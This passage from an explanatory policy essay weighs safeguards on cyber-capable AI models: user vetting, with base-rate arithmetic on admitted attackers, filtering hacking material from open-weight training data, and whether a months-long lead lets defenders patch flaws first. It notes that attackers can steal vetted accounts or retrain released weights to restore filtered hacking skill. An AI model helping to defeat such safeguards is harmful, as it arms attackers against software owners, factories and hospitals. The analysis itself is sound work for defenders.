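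Vetting users suits a capability that both attackers and defenders want. A bug hunter and a criminal may ask for exactly the same exploit, and vetting lets the developer judge the user instead of guessing the purpose of each request. But a vetting programme that admits few users excludes many real defenders, and expanding it is likely to let in some attackers.

Suppose that 100,000 people apply and 1% are malicious. If the developer rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the others, it admits 50 attackers and turns away 9,900 defenders. With 200 applicants and the same percentages, it would probably admit no attackers, but fewer than 200 defenders would benefit. Attackers could also steal an approved user's account. The developer can monitor use and withdraw access, but not once people have downloaded the weights.

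Developers of open-weight models therefore need a safeguard built into the model. One option is to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this reduces a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and the previous model scored 30%.

With the filtering, the score rises by 50 percentage points from one model to the next instead of 60, so the developer gives up a sixth of the improvement. The model's failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but it can still solve four tasks in five. A model may learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful.

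Once the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the model on the kind of material its developer filtered out of the training data. When Meta considers an open release, it tests the model on the assumption that attackers will train it further. A single hacking score doesn't show whether filtering affects zero-day discovery and n-day exploitation equally, or how much it reduces the model's value to defenders.

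### Whether a few months are enough

The main objection to all these limits is that their effect lasts only months, because other developers catch up and one of them eventually publishes its weights. Google writes that its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". Meanwhile, the developer imposing the limits loses sales, and defenders outside the programme go without the best tools.

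A lead of a few months may be long enough to repair the most important code. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about 10 weeks on average to find and patch one flaw, and users take another nine to install the patch. The total of 134 days is slightly less than the 143 days between Glasswing's launch and the due date for GLM 5.3's weights. If the same team had to find and patch two flaws one after the other, users would not finish installing the second patch until about day 205. The lead is therefore long enough only for owners who can repair many flaws in parallel.

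Large browser makers and cloud companies can do this, and their users receive updates quickly. Factories mostly can't benefit in time. If a supplier takes 96 days to produce a fix, 47 of the 143 days remain, and a factory that does maintenance every 180 days has a 26% chance of installing the fix in that time.

Attackers can reach firewalls and remote-access products directly from the internet, but owners often have to wait for the manufacturer's update, as with the PHP flaws in October. A head start of a few months could still protect many of these devices if their manufacturers were among the first to receive the model. Meta's examples of who might get early access are major software providers, widely used open-source projects and security services. These would include some of the manufacturers, but few of the factories and hospitals that depend on their products.
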